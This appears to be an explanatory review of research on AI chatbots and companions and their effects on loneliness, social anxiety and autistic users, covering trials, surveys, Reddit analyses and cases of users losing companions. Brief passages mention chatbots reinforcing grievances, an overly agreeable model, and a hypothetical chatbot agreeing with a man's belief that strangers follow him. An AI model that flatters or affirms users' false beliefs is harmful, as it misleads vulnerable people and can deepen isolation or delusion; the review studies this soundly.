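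404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot called Sam or kept a journal. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and was instructed to listen actively and show empathy. Both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the amount of conversation doesn't explain the difference between them.

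*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy doesn't explain why Sam helped less with loneliness. Students' negative moods eased right after texting Sam, which fits the brief relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that supporting someone else is part of what makes a person less lonely. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group, which Sam could not. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, while very few students kept talking to Sam.

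The comparison was somewhat uneven. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and De Freitas objects that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start. The human partners also lived on the same campus and could become friends, so the trial compared Sam with meeting someone new as much as with texting a person.

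If the result holds more widely, a university would help lonely first-years more by pairing them up than by giving them a chatbot. The result is less informative about people who cannot easily use such an introduction. A socially anxious student might dread messaging a stranger every day. An autistic student might find a random partner exhausting but get on very well with one who shares a specific interest. For someone who has nobody to text, the more relevant comparison in this trial is between the chatbot and journaling, and the chatbot did no better.

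### Four weeks of personal conversations

The largest of these trials, with 12,365 participants, found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. By the end, the AI group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and, as Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family in person.

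The participants had found their AI conversations pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. This would reconcile the trial with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, because a user could feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier after a month if some of those conversations replaced dinner with a sister.

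This is the most direct experimental evidence for displacement, because the researchers measured both feelings and contact with people, and both got worse. But a trial with more than 12,000 participants can detect very small effects, so the effect may be clear but small. Many participants would probably never have talked to AI about their personal lives if they hadn't been told to, and having to discuss one's problems every day could itself be unpleasant. The result is also an average across adults in general, which could hide a benefit for people who already ate dinner alone.

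De Freitas, by contrast, describes a smaller six-week trial in which university students who received a companion designed to support wellbeing became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. The results may differ because these students received a companion built for wellbeing, whereas the French participants chose their own AI tools.

### What the ChatGPT trial randomised and what it did not

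*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that people often cite as proof that heavy chatbot use makes users lonely. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic).

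The differences between these groups were tiny. Participants with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed (coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one). They also scored lower on emotional dependence, meaning distress when the chatbot is unavailable and reliance on it that is hard to control. Participants assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03), in line with the French trial, but less dependent.

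The analysis compared people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, but the assigned mode affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice. A text user who spends as long with ChatGPT as the average voice user is probably unusually keen on chatting by text. Adjusting for time therefore undoes some of the balance that random assignment created between the groups.

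In the widely cited result, people who chose to spend more time each day using ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues did not assign how much time people spent. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but this does not account for events during the study. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he becomes lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. He would contribute to this pattern even if the conversations did him good.

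The trial also cannot establish whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because all participants used it. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Longer studies also find that heavier use and loneliness go together, but they too cannot establish whether one causes the other.

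### Two weeks without AI

Existing users already have a chatbot, so researchers can't easily study its effects by giving them one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI services. Most participants were not companion users. 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

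The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their general mood did not change. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial ended, making it one of the few results here that lasted beyond the experiment.

Participants' comments suggest how this happened. About 8% described asking people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as getting a recipe from a relative or brainstorming with a colleague. Even small requests like these give people a reason to contact each other. Participants who had been using ChatGPT the longest benefited most from stopping, but the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues think AI may gradually become part of people's routines.

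The results call for caution, partly because everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, and the bonus for staying off AI was $80 for two weeks but $5.71 for one day. The trial also admitted only people willing to stop for money, which probably excluded those who rely on AI most. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group had dropped out by the end.

The same break could affect some autistic users differently, because someone who finds phoning a colleague too exhausting might not ask anyone. This would not be visible in the average result, and a trial would need many more participants to report results for autistic people separately.

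### Therapy and training for socially anxious and autistic people

Trials with socially anxious people have tested chatbots as therapy rather than as companions. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults whose questionnaire scores indicated social anxiety disorder to one of two therapy chatbots or a waiting list for four weeks. One chatbot used cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people test their fears by gradually facing the situations they avoid. The other used psychodynamic therapy, in which people explore hidden feelings and recurring patterns in their relationships.

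Both chatbot groups improved by about nine points on a 68-point social anxiety scale, but the waiting-list group improved by almost seven. At the end of treatment, neither chatbot was clearly better than waiting (d = 0.43 for the psychodynamic version and 0.18 for the cognitive behavioural one). A month later the effect sizes had grown to 0.65 and 0.51, and only the psychodynamic result was statistically significant. About a third of the chatbot groups did not complete the assessment at the end of treatment, so the later figures may overrepresent people who got on well with the chatbot.

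The change after treatment ended contrasts with a companion's benefit, which seems to peak when the conversation stops. Therapy aims to leave people with something they can use without the chatbot. It can also be unpleasant. Of the 45 treated participants who answered a questionnaire about side effects, 69% reported at least one that they blamed on the treatment, most often the return of bad memories. A companion that always soothes its user avoids this discomfort, but it may also help a socially anxious person avoid the situations they need to face to get better.

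Not feeling judged was still part of the appeal. One participant found it easier to be themselves with the chatbot than with people, whose expectations they usually tried to meet. Another wanted limits on daily use because the app "just keeps responding no matter what".

Good results from therapy chatbots therefore don't establish that companions work. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and assessed the two separately. It found the strongest evidence for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots, while evidence that companions reduce loneliness for long was only beginning to emerge. A larger trial, with 263 participants, also concerned therapy, and psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety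 disorder*).

In the trial of therapy chatbots, 31 of the 102 participants answered yes to a single question about whether they had a diagnosis of ADHD or autism. Among treated participants, those who answered yes finished about 6.6 points more anxious than the others, after adjusting for their anxiety at the start. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the chatbots demanded too much self-organisation and offered too little human support.

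That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The analysis included only 38 people, and it cannot separate autistic participants from those with ADHD because one question covered both conditions. It also left out the people on the waiting list. Neurodivergent people may have improved less over those weeks with or without a chatbot, perhaps because some of their anxiety came from workplaces and social settings that had not changed. The researchers would have to compare treated and untreated neurodivergent participants to find out whether the therapy worked less well for them.

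Training in conversation skills has a different goal from companionship. Suppose an autistic man wants to know what to say when a colleague mentions that her dog has died. A companion might let him talk about how awkward he felt, and would succeed if he felt less alone. A training chatbot would give him similar situations to practise and comment on his answers, and would succeed if he found something to say the next time a colleague had bad news. A trial of training therefore has to observe participants' conversations with other people before and after the training, because better answers to the chatbot could mean only that they have learned which answers it rewards.

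Researchers also have to ask whether the user wanted the new skill. If other people rate his conversation more highly but he comes home exhausted from monitoring every sentence, the program has taught him to mask. A fuller trial would record how tiring he found the conversations. It would also record whether his colleagues had become any better at understanding him, because misunderstandings can come from them as well as from him.

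## Surveys and studies that follow users over months

The experiments with lonely and socially anxious users lasted between 15 minutes and six weeks, and most of them told people to talk to a chatbot. Surveys can include people who chose to use one, and some researchers have followed the same people for up to a year. But these studies did not randomly assign people to use a companion, so a link between use and loneliness can have several explanations. The size of the link also depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

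### Autistic traits and attachment to ChatGPT

Suriano, Fabio and Plebe (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*, asked 286 Italians who used ChatGPT at least once a week how attached they felt to it. The researchers recruited them through WhatsApp contacts and social media, and 69% were students. Participants also answered 50 questions about autistic traits and six about social anxiety, and took a test in which they chose the emotion that best matched a photograph of someone's eyes.

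People with more autistic traits were slightly more attached to ChatGPT (r = 0.176), but the correlation is so weak that a trait score is almost useless for predicting who will become attached. Trait scores explained about 3% of the variation in attachment. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average traits would also be above average in attachment, compared with 44 of every 100 people with below-average traits.

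Most participants also felt little attachment. The scale has 12 statements, such as "I feel affection for ChatGPT", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. The average total was 21.7, or less than 2 per statement, so people with more autistic traits mostly just disagreed a little less strongly. (The lowest total in the paper is 9, which must be a mistake, because twelve answers of 1 already add up to 12.)

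Suriano and colleagues thought that difficulty reading other people's emotions might explain the link. A text conversation has no facial expressions to interpret, so it could especially appeal to someone who finds faces hard to read. In the study's statistical model, people with more autistic traits did worse on the eyes test, and people who did worse on the test were more attached to ChatGPT.

The evidence for this explanation does not meet the paper's own standard. Because the researchers were running many tests, they decided to count a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.003. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no link.) The p-value was 0.004 for the link between the eyes test and attachment, and 0.006 for the whole pathway from traits through the eyes test to attachment. Both results would pass the usual threshold of 0.05,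 so they are suggestive, but the paper presents them as established. Even if the pathway is real, it accounts for less than a third of an already small correlation. Researchers also dispute what the eyes test measures, as Suriano and colleagues acknowledge. The test can't show how well other people read the person taking it, which is half of the double empathy problem.

The study didn't select participants for an autism diagnosis. The average trait score was 20.7 out of 50, and clinicians often use 29 as a cut-off for further assessment. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one participant in ten reached that cut-off, or fewer than 30 people. Some of them would not be autistic, and some autistic people score below it. The paper's conclusion that people with autistic traits "tend to develop an emotional attachment" to ChatGPT is therefore too strong, especially since everyone has some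 autistic traits.

Social anxiety had almost no correlation with attachment (r = 0.027), even though people with more autistic traits tended to be more socially anxious (r = 0.527). Researchers therefore can't assume that a finding about autistic traits also applies to socially anxious people.

### Why social anxiety predicts reliance but not affection

A survey in China had a very different result for social anxiety. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, gave the same six social anxiety questions to 395 adults who had used a chatbot in the past six months, but asked about dependence instead of attachment. The correlation between social anxiety and dependence was 0.623, which corresponds to about 39% of the variation in dependence.

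The two studies measured different kinds of relationship with a chatbot. The Italian team took a scale that marketing researchers had developed to measure how fond customers are of a brand and replaced the brand with ChatGPT. The Chinese survey measured how much people rely on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions.

Suppose a socially anxious man who is afraid of sounding stupid has ChatGPT check every message to his landlord and asks it what to say when he rings the dentist. He would score high on reliance, but he may feel no affection for ChatGPT. An autistic woman who spends an hour every Sunday telling a chatbot about medieval bridges, and never asks it for advice, could score low on reliance and feel strong affection for it.

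Suriano and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Social anxiety leads people to avoid situations, while attachment draws them towards someone or something. A chatbot could therefore spare an anxious person the fear of being judged without that person becoming emotionally attached to it.

The difference between the scales probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Shen and colleagues' respondents answered every question in one sitting on the same seven-point scale, and the survey's four main measures all correlated strongly with one another. Someone who felt low that day may have given gloomier answers about their anxiety, their friends and their ability to cope. But the Italian participants also rated their own anxiety and attachment in a single questionnaire, so this can't be the full explanation either. The Chinese respondents were also older, and 84% had a bachelor's degree as their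 highest qualification. Giving both scales to the same people would help show how much of the gap comes from the scales.

Shen and colleagues warn against treating a high dependence score as addiction. People who relied more on chatbots were less resilient, meaning less able to recover from setbacks, but the link was small once the researchers took social anxiety into account. The link between social anxiety and reliance was somewhat weaker among people who felt well supported by family and friends, as we would expect if anxious people turn to chatbots partly because they have no one else. But this effect of support explained only another 0.7% of the differences in reliance, so having supportive friends and family did not make anxious people much less likely to rely on a chatbot.

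### Do these scales measure addiction?

Many researchers go further and write about AI addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most were one-off surveys, more than half sampled students, and 17 came from China. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, and researchers have mostly taken their criteria from work on gambling, gaming and social media. These criteria include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it to feel satisfied) and withdrawal (the person feels bad without it). One study borrowed seven questions from a fast-food addiction scale.

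Borrowing criteria is reasonable if researchers then check whether they fit. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of these scales take it for granted that problematic chatbot use works like gambling. Such scales could miss someone who has gradually come to prefer a companion to friends but feels no craving and never needs a larger dose. They can also give high scores to people who have no problem. The review quotes these four statements from a single scale for AI dependence:

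| Statement | What agreement could mean | Who might agree without being harmed |
|---|---|---|
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | Loss of control | Someone in the middle of an absorbing project |
| "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | Emotional attachment | Someone who enjoys the conversations and also sees friends |
| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | Distress when it is unavailable | An autistic person who uses it to communicate when unable to speak |
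| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | Habit or convenience | Almost any satisfied user |

A total score doesn't show these differences. One person could score highly because they stay up until four every morning and have failed several times to cut down, and another because they like ChatGPT and find it useful. Only the first shows signs of emotional dependence. Dagnino and colleagues similarly argue that attachment and habit are not problems in themselves, and that researchers should look for loss of control, distress or real damage to a person's daily life.

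The studies in the review report craving, distress and use that people struggle to control, so some users clearly have a serious problem. But they don't establish an addictive disorder or show how common one would be. Higher scores for problematic use consistently went with depression, and several studies also found links with loneliness and social anxiety. It is unclear which came first. In one study, users who felt judged by an AI also had higher scores, which suggests that chatbots don't free everybody from the fear of judgement.

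Taking the chatbot away tests for withdrawal more directly. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks reported no change in their general mood, which is some evidence against widespread withdrawal among ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence about companion users, because few of them took part.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. The survey measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging.

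Participants who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than those who came for entertainment or information, or out of curiosity. The gap was 0.48 in the units of the analysis, about the same as the gap between single participants and those in a relationship (0.47). It shrank to 0.22 in a separate model that adjusted for how many friends and relatives people could confide in but left out how intensively they used chatbots. Some of the gap may exist because people with few confidants are both less happy and more likely to want a companion.

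How many participants counted as companion users depended on the question. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an account of the research by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that just under 12% chose companionship as their main purpose, but slightly more than half described their chatbot with a word such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among companion users on both definitions, and also when they judged people's purposes from the chat histories. This makes the link more convincing, although people who donated their chats had lower well-being and told chatbots more about themselves than those who did not.

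More intensive users reported higher well-being overall (0.27), but the researchers' measure of intensity covers much more than time. Two of its seven questions are about how long people spend on Character.AI each day and how many chatbots they feel able to confide in. Others are about whether they are proud to tell people that they use chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. People who are generally happy and confident may be more willing to talk proudly about a hobby, so the result could reflect enthusiasm as much as heavy use. In the analysis based on chat histories, intensity had no clear link with well-being.

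In the same paper, the negative link between companionship and well-being was stronger among intensive Character.AI users. This was because people who used chatbots for other purposes had higher well-being the more intensively they used them, by 0.30 for each unit of intensity. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the slope was 0.31 lower, or almost exactly zero, so intensive users were about as happy as light ones. The pattern appeared with only one of the three definitions of companionship.

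Among people who mainly wanted companionship, those who disclosed more personal matters had lower well-being. In the conversations where users disclosed the most, 61% of the content the researchers classified concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. One user asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Confiding distress or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot could be harmful if the chatbot responds badly or the user delays seeking help. But people in distress also have more distress to talk about, and this alone could explain the result.

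### Users with few people to confide in

Stanford HAI reports that intensive use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the paper's own figures suggest the opposite. The table gives rough estimates of well-being, calculated from the published coefficients, for people one standard deviation above or below average in intensity of use and in the number of people they could confide in. Zero is the average participant's well-being.

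| | Few people to confide in | Many people to confide in |
|---|---|---|
| Light chatbot use | −0.87 | +0.37 |
| Intensive chatbot use | −0.15 | +0.65 |

Intensive users were better off than light users whether they had few confidants or many, and the difference was larger among people with few (0.72) than among those with many (0.28). Zhang and colleagues instead compare people with many confidants to people with few. Having many is associated with a gain of 1.24 for light users but only 0.80 for intensive ones, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of friendship. Both comparisons use the same four numbers from the table, but the first looks like compensation and the second a little like displacement.

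Both readings are uncertain because simpler explanations exist. People with many confidants may already be near the top of the well-being scale, which leaves less room for further differences. Three of the six well-being questions are also about loneliness, support and belonging, so people with few confidants will score low partly by definition.

For companionship in particular, the survey found no sign that users with few confidants fared better or worse than others. The estimated difference was 0.07, with an uncertainty range of −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest benefit is possible. Diyi Yang, who heads the lab, says in the Stanford HAI article that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Some participants blamed chatbots for making them withdraw from people, while others said chatbots had eased their loneliness. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they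 couldn't measure whether anyone had become lonelier. The chat histories also end in January 2025, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, and its predictors included neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions often), social network size and problematic use. Heavy use could still be harmful. If long hours with a companion lead to problematic use, which then makes people lonelier, a model that includes problematic use will show little direct effect of the hours.

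Liu and colleagues also sorted users into seven profiles. Some users seemed to gain social confidence, while others were at risk of becoming more isolated. But a profile describes how someone is doing at one moment, so a confident user may have been confident before opening the app.

### Two arrows between loneliness and use

Loneliness may lead people to use companions, and using companions may in turn change how lonely they are. For example, a man who moves to a new city where he knows nobody might start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. According to the displacement hypothesis, talking to the chatbot makes him lonelier, and according to the compensation hypothesis, it makes him less lonely.

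Because lonelier people are more likely to use a companion, a survey can make a helpful companion look harmful. Suppose 100 people have a loneliness score of 70 and another 100 have a score of 20. Forty of the lonelier people and ten of the others start using a companion, which lowers each user's score by 10 points. The users now average 50 (forty score 60 and ten score 10), while the non-users average 40. A survey would find that users are 10 points lonelier than non-users, even though the companion helped every user.

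Something else, such as a breakup, can also cause both. Researchers can adjust for such causes only if they asked about them.

A single survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to use companions or companion use makes them lonelier, but researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can see which came first. They can check whether, among people who used companions equally in January, the lonelier ones use them more in May, and whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier users are lonelier in May. A breakup in March could still mislead them by increasing both loneliness and use. Random assignment prevents loneliness from determining who uses companions, but few people will let researchers control their social life for a year.

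### Four surveys over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence that turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and that loneliness predicts turning to AI. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months.

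People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next survey, four months later. People who increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Loneliness and social chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other.

Folk and Dunn found stronger evidence that loneliness predicts later chatbot use than that chatbot use predicts later loneliness. They measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader set of questions about social connection. Loneliness on either measure predicted later chatbot use. Chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict a loss of social connection.

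In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says the difference arises because a person's general sense of connection is part of a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. This is plausible, but a single question is also a less reliable measure than a longer set, and the result could be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and ask readers not to draw strong conclusions. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use therefore seems fairly strong, but the evidence that chatbot use affects loneliness is still tentative.

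The study has other weaknesses that make the reverse link less certain. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have had a different year from those who continued. Each survey also covered the previous four months together. If a woman became isolated in February and started using a companion in March, her answers in April would not show which came first. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use later, so they are less likely to explain the results. But the list left out many other causes of loneliness, such as illness or a falling-out with a friend.

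"Social purposes" was also a broad category that included asking for advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship, and these uses may have opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science describes another of Dunn's studies, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used the AI for an unrelated task. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

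This was an experiment, so it is better evidence of cause than the year of surveys, although it covers a much narrower use. Rehearsing with a chatbot could lead to more contact with people for a socially anxious person who has put off talking to a flatmate for weeks. Practising with an overly positive chatbot also did not make participants rate the real conversation worse. A longitudinal study that separated rehearsal from companionship might find that they have opposite effects on loneliness.

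The averages also don't show what happens to the people with the least company. According to the Association for Psychological Science, it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and Dunn calls this an urgent question. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper meals. This seems like sensible advice for someone who can choose between a chatbot and a friend, but it is less clear how it applies to someone who has had no friend to call for years.

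The sample was also too small to answer the question for autistic people. If 1% to 2% of participants were autistic, there would have been 21 to 43 of them. If they used chatbots for social purposes as often as everyone else, only six to 13 would have been doing so at any one time.

### Posts and recorded conversations

Studies that follow people for months need a comparison group as much as trials do. The same article reports Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people. Each year from 2005 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, people spoke on average 338 fewer words per day than the year before. Without a comparison group, a researcher who followed companion users for several years and found them talking less to other people might mistake this older trend for an effect of the companions.

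*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) built such a comparison from Reddit posts. The researchers matched people who had started using AI companions with similar Reddit users who had not, then compared how the two groups' language changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose companion users mention loneliness in 10 of every 1,000 posts before they start and 14 afterwards, while the matched users go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is three extra posts per 1,000, because one of the four additional posts would probably have appeared anyway.

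After people took up AI companions, they used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison group. They also wrote more about relationships with other people. The increase in distressed language is concerning, and the comparison group makes it unlikely that a general change on Reddit caused it.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the companions, and this assumption could easily be false. If a man's marriage ends in June and he downloads Replika in July, his posts may have resembled his match's until May. They would become sadder in the summer with or without Replika, but the researchers would attribute the change to the app. They can match people on what they wrote earlier, but not on a crisis that had not yet happened.

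Posts are also an uncertain measure of feelings. Someone who joins a forum about AI companions may reply to other people's posts about loneliness, which adds to the number of such posts without making anybody lonelier. Some users may find it easier to admit to dark thoughts after practising with a companion, which could be a good sign. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, which helps to show what companions meant to them but can't correct the comparison between the groups. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood says the effects depend strongly on context and warns users not to assume that what feels good now will be good for them in the long term.

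Conversation records show what people do with a chatbot, which they may not remember accurately or want to admit in a survey. In *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, Jason Phang of OpenAI and colleagues analysed roughly 3 million spoken conversations from 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. They used language models to search the conversations for signs of loneliness and dependence, and for more specific behaviour such as seeking support or calling ChatGPT by a pet name. The study is a companion to the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues.

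This approach can follow far more people than interviews can, and it can detect a gradual change that the user hasn't noticed. But a user may mean a pet name as a joke, and an unhappy person who writes or speaks very plainly may show few of the signs the software looks for. The study also covered heavy users of one company's product, and that company employed some of the researchers. Most importantly, a recording ends when the user closes the app, so it can't show whether the user then called a friend or cancelled dinner with one. The compensation and displacement hypotheses differ on how companion use affects this contact with other people.

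## Individual cases of loss and severe harm

A detailed account of one person can include what happened after the app closed, which conversation records leave out. It can show that a harm is possible and how it can come about, for example how a software update can lead to months of grief, but not how common the harm is, because nobody counts the similar users who were not harmed.

A case also rarely shows whether the chatbot was the decisive cause. Suppose a man loses his job, stops sleeping, talks to ChatGPT all night and comes to believe that strangers are following him. The lack of sleep could have led to both the conversations and the belief, the conversations could have kept him awake, or an illness that was already beginning could explain everything. His chat log might show whether he held the belief before ChatGPT agreed with it, but not whether he would have come to believe it without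 the chatbot.

### Andrea and Xander

In *Tinged with Heartbreak*, Hollis (2026) tells the story of Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman, and Xander, her Replika companion. Hollis, a doctoral researcher in psychology at Queen's University Belfast, found Andrea through a Reddit forum for Replika users in May 2025. Hollis and Andrea corresponded by email and direct message until October.

Andrea had a husband, a career and a therapist, so she was not isolated in the usual sense. But she masked her autistic traits at work, and she described Xander as her first real friendship "in decades". She could communicate with Xander in her own way and in writing, which she preferred. She turned to Xander during sensory meltdowns and autistic burnout, a state of deep exhaustion. She could feel some of the comfort of touch and company without the sensory overload that physical contact causes her.

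Then an update changed Xander's writing style, memories, gender and relationship status with Andrea. After a later reset, only the name remained. Andrea tried to restore Xander with prompts and saved conversations, following advice from other Replika users. She also tried ChatGPT, Gemini and another companion app, Nomi, but said she could not "connect the same way with another AI again". She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for her subscriptions while trying to get a refund.

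Hollis interprets this as disenfranchised grief, the sociologist Kenneth Doka's term for grief over a loss that a person cannot openly acknowledge or publicly mourn. Someone whose chatbot has changed doesn't get the cards, time off work and understanding from colleagues that a widow gets, and may be afraid to mention the loss. "I try not to cry in front of my husband", Andrea said. Even her therapist, a grief specialist, recognised the loss only some of the time.

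The loss was also ambiguous, like that of a relative who has gone missing. Xander's name was still in the app, and Andrea could hope that another update would restore the rest. She had no say in the company's change and little idea why it was made.

The study makes a good case that an update can cause serious grief even in someone who has a partner and professional help. But it relies on one person's account, and Hollis had limited means of checking what Andrea said about Xander or even herself. Andrea also came from a forum that attracts committed users, so we can't infer from her experience how autistic Replika users usually react.

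Her grief doesn't show whether Xander was good for her, since people also grieve when bad marriages end. Hollis reports that Xander helped her to unmask, which sounds like compensation. But the relief depended on a product its maker could change at any time, so Hollis suggests notice periods before changes and a way to keep an older version.

### Other users who lost a companion

Many Replika users had a similar shock in 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay from the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* examined Reddit posts from before and after the change. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI systems.

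An app update is useful to researchers because it reaches all users at once. Breakups and bereavements also make people post about their mental health, but thousands of users would not have had them in the same week. More than 99% of posts were not about mental health, and the rise in those that were could still overstate the harm if upset users posted more than usual while contented ones stayed quiet.

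*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) also asked users to imagine losing their companion. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology or product they considered, and to mourn only a pet more. De Freitas points out that the difference was specific to mourning, since they did not expect to be much more disappointed than they would be over losing an app or a car. But people predict their feelings imperfectly, as the experiments on loneliness showed.

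OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 also upset users, though De Freitas reports less sadness and fewer descriptions of total loss than after the Replika update. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers after protests. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

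According to the Daily Dot's *ChatGPT retiring specific models ahead of Valentine's Day*, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even so, that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

There is little evidence on neurodivergent users. Amaya, an autistic ChatGPT user, told a journalist that losing the older model's warmth mirrored how society dismisses autistic people. Lee and colleagues interviewed people with AI partners after the change, and several had ADHD or were autistic. Neither source shows that neurodivergent users found the withdrawal harder than others did. OpenAI had a reason to make GPT-5 less agreeable, because a model that agrees too readily can endanger other users.

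### The robot that stopped talking

Children can lose a companion too. Moxie, a small blue robot with an animated face, played games and held open-ended conversations. Embodied released it in 2020, and it cost $799. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes it as a companion for children aged 5 to 10, while Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reports that Embodied made it specifically with autistic children in mind. In AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children*, the father of an autistic boy writes that Moxie helped autistic users practise communicating and managing their emotions through play.

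Moxie's conversations depended on a language model running on outside servers that Embodied had to pay for. In late 2024 an expected investment fell through and Embodied announced that it would close. It offered no refunds, but sent parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes parents' reactions from Sara Harrison's August 2026 story for MIT Technology Review. One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed."

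Embodied later released software for running Moxie at home. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told families to install the software before its servers closed, by January 30, but offered no customer support and referred questions to Reddit and TikTok. Whether a child kept the robot could therefore depend on a parent's computer skills. Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied the company's messages and owners' reactions online, and concluded that Embodied had left parents to handle both the technical work and the emotional fallout.

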